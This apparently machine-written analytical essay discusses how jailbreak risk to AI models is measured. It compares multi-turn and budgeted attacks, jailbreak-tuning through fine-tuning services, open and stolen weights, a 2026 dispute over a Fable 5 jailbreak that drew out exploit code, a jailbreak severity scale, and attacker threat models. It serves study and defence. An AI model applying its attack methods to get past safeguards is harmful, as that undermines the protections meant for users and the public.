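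The kind of request also matters, because single messages worked best on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. Most of the failures counted in a low overall rate may therefore be mild, and a developer can infer little from that rate about whether the model would help with weapons, in either format.

In the study's cleanest comparison, which varied only the reasoning setting, conversational attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast had a success rate 44.83 percentage points lower with reasoning on than with it off. If customers can choose the setting, attackers can too, so the relevant rate is the higher one, measured with reasoning off.

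Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative rather than causal, and they tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product. Their results are good evidence that a model with a low success rate for single-message attacks may still fail against someone who keeps talking. To isolate the effect of conversation length, a tester would have to use the same requests in both formats, allow the same number of answers, and compare scripted follow-ups with adaptive ones. Gray Swan's benchmarks cover newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, but their headline figures combine single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so they don't show whether the gap between the two has narrowed.

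### The number of calls to the target

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead compares 11 attacks at a fixed budget of target calls. Each answer from the target counts as one call, even if the attacker requests several at once. The paper's measure, ASR@B, is ASR@N with the budget B counted in target calls. The attacker can learn from earlier answers, but each call starts a new conversation, which removes the effect of conversation length.

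The ranking of the attacks depends on B. On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers compared best-of-N sampling with TAP, a method related to PAIR that tries several rewordings in parallel and drops the weak ones.

| Target calls per request | TAP | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |

Such reversals also appeared in the forecasting experiments. He and colleagues add that the most successful attack depends on the target model. On GPT-4o, with 100 calls each, TAP succeeded on 85.0% of requests and best-of-N on 54.5%. Rainbow Teaming, another automated attack, had a success rate of 98% on Llama-3.1-70B and zero on one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

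Attacks written by hand did surprisingly well with small budgets. One fixed template succeeded on 62% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B with a single call, and neither PAIR nor best-of-N had reached that rate after ten calls. A set of eight such templates reached 95.5%. The attacker runs out of templates after eight calls, so a larger budget doesn't help.

A realistic value of B depends on the operator. If a company suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests, someone with one account may have five calls, while someone with a thousand accounts has thousands. A tester who wants a lower bound for the person with one account should use the best attack at B = 5, not the best one at B = 100.

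Calls to the target are only part of the work an attack requires. ReNeLLM, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request, needed an average of 3.9 target calls and succeeded on 98.7% of requests, averaged over five models. It did this partly by calling the attacker's own model many times before contacting the target. The operator sees only a handful of messages, so account limits do little against such an attacker.

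Best-of-N averaged 64.2 calls per request on GPT-4o, but this includes the 45.5% of requests that failed and used all 100 calls. Successful requests took about 34 calls on average.

He and colleagues gave every attack that needs a helper model the same small one, with 7 billion parameters. This makes the comparison fairer, but probably understates what those attacks can do for someone with a better helper. Another model, Llama Guard 4, did the grading, and its false positives may inflate the results at larger budgets.

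### Fine-tuning services and open weights

Some companies let customers train a private copy of a closed model on their own examples. The customer never receives the weights but can change how the copy behaves, so tests of the original model's refusals do not cover the copy. Murphy and colleagues used such services for jailbreak-tuning, which produced more harmful output than well-known prompt attacks did.

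A fine-tuning service can also help someone attack the original model. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets and colleagues, 2025) used information returned by Google's fine-tuning service to find prompt injections against Gemini models, and reports success rates of 65% to 82%. The finished attack is text, so if a customer with fine-tuning access publishes it, people who can only chat may be able to use it. A threat model should therefore specify what access the attacker has while preparing the attack as well as while carrying it out.

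Releasing a model's weights changes how to interpret a tampering test. Suppose a model scores 0.9 for harmfulness after fine-tuning. If the weights are secret, 0.9 is probably an overestimate of what prompts can achieve. If anyone can download the weights, 0.9 is a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve, because the attacker can repeat the testers' fine-tuning and may improve on it.

Filters and account bans also don't restrict an attacker who runs a downloaded model on their own computers. The number of attempts depends only on how much computing the attacker can pay for, and a company that discovers a weakness can't fix the copies already downloaded. The main remaining limit is what the model can do when it cooperates fully. OpenAI tested this limit before releasing gpt-oss by fine-tuning a copy for dangerous tasks.

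All of this applies equally to a closed model if someone steals it.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew a commercial model because of a disagreement about what counts as a serious jailbreak. It had released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for everyone.

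According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order gave no details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic said the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that the flaws found this way were minor and already known.

In a fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic said that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

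The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and had lifted the export controls on both models by 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve the model, and cites a letter in which he reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively. Neither statement gives a technical assessment of the jailbreak, so the public account of what it achieved comes mostly from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing it down.

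Whether the safeguards failed depends on the behaviour B. Anthropic had set its filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and argued that the jailbreak only got requests within this margin past the filters. The attack succeeded if B is "the model does something the filter should have blocked", but Anthropic's tests indicate that it failed if B is "the model gives an attacker something they couldn't get elsewhere".

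The second definition is closer to what a government should care about. Without some such standard, any bypass would justify a recall, and Anthropic is probably right that no current model would avoid one. But its evidence is narrower than its argument requires. The weaker models matched the outputs in Amazon's report, which may not be the best the technique can produce. Someone might use the same technique on a program with flaws that only Fable 5 can find. A direct test would apply it to tasks that Mythos 5 can solve and the weaker models cannot. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but in its announcement it does not describe such a test or report how many attempts each model needed and how much guidance it received.

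Anthropic described the whole episode as routine defensive work, but its later list of what Fable 5's filters should block puts exploit development in the second most serious category, high-risk dual use. A demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability seems to belong in that category. The June 12 statement had mentioned only the discovery of flaws.

If a jailbreak's severity is judged against what other models can do, then once one company releases a capable model with poor safeguards, the same jailbreak on everyone else's models counts as less serious, because the output is now available elsewhere. The subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes a similar point, that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model.

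Anthropic says the new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. If each attempt independently had almost a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the rare answers that get through may contain too little detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure also covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it is weak evidence of how well the filter would stop an attacker who modifies that technique.

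### Grading a jailbreak's severity

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale accounts for how much capability a jailbreak adds, how widely it applies and how easy it is to deploy. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to rank software vulnerabilities.

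A draft that Anthropic published after the Fable 5 dispute uses closely related criteria and shows how such a grade can work. It covers only cybersecurity and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four points:

- **Capability gain**: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
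- **Breadth**: how many different targets or types of attack it works on
- **Ease of weaponisation**: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack
- **Discoverability**: how easily an attacker could learn the technique

If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops and assigns CJS-0. Otherwise, the grader adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. The grader may not lower this level but may raise it, for example if nobody can fix the weakness soon or if one output is dangerous enough by itself.

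According to Anthropic, the jailbreak in Amazon's report would get CJS-0 because weaker models gave the same outputs. If a direct check had shown that the technique also found flaws no other model could find, the first score would not be zero, and the rest of the scale would apply.

The same model can get a different grade as public knowledge changes. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that found the flaw just before then would have given attackers something new, but one that finds it today adds nothing because ordinary scanners detect it. Public knowledge can also raise a grade. A jailbreak technique scores zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, but it gets the full score once somebody posts it online.

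The CJS scale is useful for deciding which problem to fix first, but not for estimating the worst case. It grades a jailbreak that someone has found and reported, so a CJS-0 grade doesn't rule out a more severe jailbreak using a different prompt.

A single grade also doesn't distinguish between types of attacker. Ease of weaponisation and discoverability matter a lot for a hobbyist who copies tricks from a forum, but much less for a funded team that can spend months inventing its own. Because the scores are added, a modest jailbreak that is easy and public could get the same total as a far more powerful one that is difficult and secret. Graders can correct this by raising the grade, but doing so is optional.

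At present, developers often do the grading themselves. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and co-authors write that companies listen to outside reports but dispute their severity and set their own timetable for fixes. They say that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report a jailbreak. A shared scale would at least bring these disputes into the open, because outsiders could point to the score they think is wrong.

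### One closed model and five attackers

The table covers a hypothetical closed model that a company sells through a chat app and an API, with filters, account bans and a fine-tuning service. For each attacker, it shows which evidence best indicates what they can make the model do, and which evidence would mislead the company if it relied on it.

| Attacker | Most relevant evidence | Too weak | Too pessimistic |
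|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user with no harmful aim | Samples of real conversations; searches limited to naturalistic prompts | A short list of scripted questions | Gibberish strings, jailbreaks and fine-tuning |
| Hobbyist with published tricks and one account | Combinations of known jailbreaks; adaptive attacks within the few calls that one account allows | Fixed single messages | Results from expert teams; attacks that need the weights |
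| Funded team with many accounts | Expert time to a universal jailbreak; tests of the helpful-only model as a capability ceiling | Fixed attacks; a prize that nobody won | Assuming that prompts remove refusals as fully as fine-tuning does |
| Fine-tuning customer | Attacks through the service, including its checks on training data | Any test of the original model alone | Tampering without those checks |
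| Holder of stolen weights | Fine-tuning for the dangerous task itself, with a large budget | Tests of refusals, filters or account bans | Assuming that a correct answer is enough to cause harm |

Only the first row gives a simple statistical upper limit, and that limit applies to an average, not to V(P). If reviewers find no bad answers in 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, the rule of three puts the rate below 0.03%. At 10 million conversations a day, that still allows up to 3,000 conversations with bad answers.

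A test of known tricks, such as FAR.AI's leaderboard, is a useful guide to what the hobbyist could do. But the leaderboard left out adaptive attacks, so the company could not take a clean result on it as reassurance about the funded team.

Fine-tuning results usually overestimate what the funded team can do with prompts, but the multi-turn attack Cascade was an exception, so the company should also run strong prompt attacks.

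The rows do not strictly rank attackers by wealth or skill. A hobbyist with a credit card may be able to buy fine-tuning and move down two rows in an afternoon. The company can limit this by restricting who may use the fine-tuning service, but no restriction helps once the weights have leaked.

A low capability ceiling protects against all five attackers, but not equally. Suppose the fully cooperative model gets a dangerous task right in one answer out of 1,000, and the attacker can recognise a right answer. A hobbyist with a perfect jailbreak, whose account is banned after 50 requests, has about a 5% chance of getting a right answer. Someone with the stolen weights can generate 5,000 answers unobserved, and has a 99% chance.
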